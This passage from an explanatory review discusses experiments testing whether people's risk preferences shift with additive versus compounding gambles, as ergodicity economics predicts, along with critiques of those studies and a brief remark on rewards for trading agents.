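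Meder and colleagues also found that the growth model predicted choices better than *prospect theory*, in which people judge gains and losses separately and may give probabilities too much or too little weight. Doctor and colleagues object that Meder and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory without probability weighting. The omission matters even for a fair coin, because a person who gives the better outcome less than half the weight looks more risk-averse.

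### Economics students with a running clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed participants the numbers instead of images. They recruited 100 economics students online and analysed the responses of the 81 who passed a comprehension check. Each student made 40 choices with additive bets and 40 with compounding ones. In each set, five choices were simple checks. In the rest, the two bets had the same expected value but different risks.

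Suppose one bet multiplies wealth by 1.3 or 0.8 with equal probability, and another multiplies it by 1.15 or 0.95. Both gain 5% on average, but in the long run wealth grows by 2.0% per round with the first and 4.5% with the second, so a growth maximiser takes the second, safer bet. When bets add or subtract fixed amounts instead, equal expected values also mean equal long-run growth, so a growth maximiser has no preference.

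About half the students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, but there was no penalty for being slow. They finished in a median of 579 seconds, compared with 694 for the others. With compounding bets, the timed students chose the safer option significantly more often (P = 0.00007). With additive bets, the groups didn't differ detectably. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuitive decisions follow time averages more than expected values, although they acknowledge that the students' training in expected values may have influenced the results.

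This comparison is between timed and untimed students within each type of bet, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their attitude to risk when the dynamics changed. The incentives could also explain the result. Only the six students with the highest final wealth won a cash prize, which gave students who wanted to win a reason to take extra risk. Students without a time limit may have had more time to notice this.

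### A larger experiment with visible wealth

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the image experiment with changes that address some of the criticism. They released a preprint in 2024, and *PLOS Computational Biology* published the study in July 2026. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data, recruited 68 people and excluded 10, mostly for failing to learn the images.

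Participants saw their wealth on the screen throughout, and every choice changed it immediately. They received 500 kroner (about $75) for taking part, plus a payment proportional to their final points, which averaged another 500 kroner.

| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Results that counted | 10, chosen at random | all |
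| $\eta$ when gains add (prediction: 0) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| $\eta$ when gains compound (prediction: 1) | 1.15 | 1.06 |

In the newer study, the 95% credible intervals for $\eta$ run from −0.08 to 0.27 for additive gains and from 0.66 to 1.46 for compounding ones, so each includes its predicted value. The estimate of $\eta$ rose from the additive to the compounding condition for all 58 participants, and differences in luck or in the variance of wealth didn't explain the rise. Skjold and colleagues found similar results when they applied the same analysis to a pilot study and to the data from the original 18 participants.

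The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes it less striking that every participant moved in the same direction. The analysis also gives odds of more than $10^{100}$ to 1 in favour of the growth model, but only against a model in which $\eta$ can't change. Such odds rule out a constant $\eta$ but don't show why it changed.

The replication isn't independent either. Oliver Hulme worked on both image experiments, and Ole Peters, who started the research programme, is an author of the newer one.

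### Growth rates or rankings?

The design of the image experiments could produce the same result even if participants ignored growth. Meder and colleagues spaced the nine images evenly, in kroner on the additive day and on a logarithmic scale on the compounding day. A participant could learn only the order of the images, score them from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best, and pick the gamble with the higher total score. That gamble has the higher average gain on the additive day and the higher average change in log wealth on the compounding day. The participant would therefore look like a perfect growth maximiser without knowing that the dynamics had changed.

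The scoring rule also works in the newer experiment, although the spacing there is less regular. Skjold and colleagues removed every choice in which one gamble was plainly better, which left 126 possible choices in each session. The two gambles have equal scores in 34 of these. In the other 92, the rule always selects the gamble with the higher average gain in the additive session and the one with the higher log growth in the compounding session.

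Participants may still have learned how much each image changed their wealth, since they watched it happen. But in the test of learning they only had to pick the better of two images, and Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the ranking is enough to do that. A better design would give the nine images the same effects in both sessions at the starting wealth of 1,000. Participants who relied on rankings would then choose the same way in both sessions, while growth maximisers would switch.

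Doctor and colleagues, writing about the original experiment, argue instead that compounding outcomes are harder to assess and that people avoid gambles they don't understand well. The newer experiment reduces this problem by showing players their wealth, but doesn't remove it. An image that adds 18.4% gives 184 points to a player with 1,000 but only 37 to a player with 200, so its effect is harder to learn than that of a fixed sum. This could explain why risk aversion rises, but unlike the scoring rule, it doesn't explain why $\eta$ should rise by almost exactly 1.

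### A fixed preference applied to the whole game

Doctor and colleagues also object that the analysis treats each choice as if it were the only one. If players take later rounds into account, a fixed preference can look as if it changes with the dynamics.

Take a player with logarithmic utility over final wealth. When gains compound, later rounds multiply whatever the player has, so the player's choices always match $\eta = 1$. When gains add, a small gamble matters less if the player expects to earn much more later. A player who has 1,000 points and expects to gain another $S$ behaves roughly as if

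$$\eta = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+S},$$

or somewhat higher, because the later gains are uncertain.

In the additive session of the newer experiment, a player who always picks the gamble with the higher average gains about 31 points per round, or 5,000 over 160 rounds, if nothing limits wealth. This player's $\eta$ could therefore be as low as 0.17 at the start, which is close to the measured value. It would be at least 0.44 with 40 rounds left and a wealth of 1,000, and 1 in the last round. If participants knew roughly when the session would end, the difference between the two sessions should have shrunk towards the end. Skjold and colleagues found the shift in both halves of the choices, which counts against this explanation.

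The original experiment is even harder to explain this way. Only ten results counted, and even a participant who always chose the gamble with the higher mean would gain about 550 kroner from them on average. The same player's $\eta$ should then have been at least 0.65 on the additive day, but the measured value was 0.15.

*Expected Growth Criterion* points to a practical difficulty with the whole-game account. Participants in the original experiment didn't know how many choices they would face, and working backwards from the last one would have been too complex for most supercomputers. A realistic version would need to describe the shortcuts people use instead.

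### Differences between people

In its strict form, the growth model gives everyone the same $\eta$ under the same dynamics. Skjold and colleagues found that people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. They conclude that a complete theory must include both the dynamics and personal traits, although the dynamics had the larger effect in their experiment. This gives some support to Ford and Kay's argument that a general theory of choice can't leave out psychology.

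It is also unclear how far the results apply outside the laboratory. Participants in both image experiments were mostly young adults gambling with money they had just received, and they couldn't lose any of their own. Meder and colleagues limit their claims to the people they tested and to wealth within the game.

In everyday life, nobody tells people which dynamics they face. Peters and Adamou hold that behaviour reflects the situation people believe they are in. An investor who avoids a risky fund might dislike risk or might expect losses to compound, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. Unless researchers measure such beliefs separately, they can fit the growth model to almost any choice by assuming a suitable belief.

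### From human choices to machines

Even if further experiments confirm the shift, they won't settle whether people ought to maximise growth, because Samuelson's objection doesn't depend on how people behave.

Baumann and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence that the growth approach predicts human behaviour better. They add that it is more general than psychological theories because it also applies to machines, which have no psychology. The mathematics applies to machines, but the three studies don't strengthen the case for using it there. A trading agent learns from whatever reward its designer chooses, regardless of how people behave. Evidence about which reward works better has to come from training agents, as in the coin-toss experiments.
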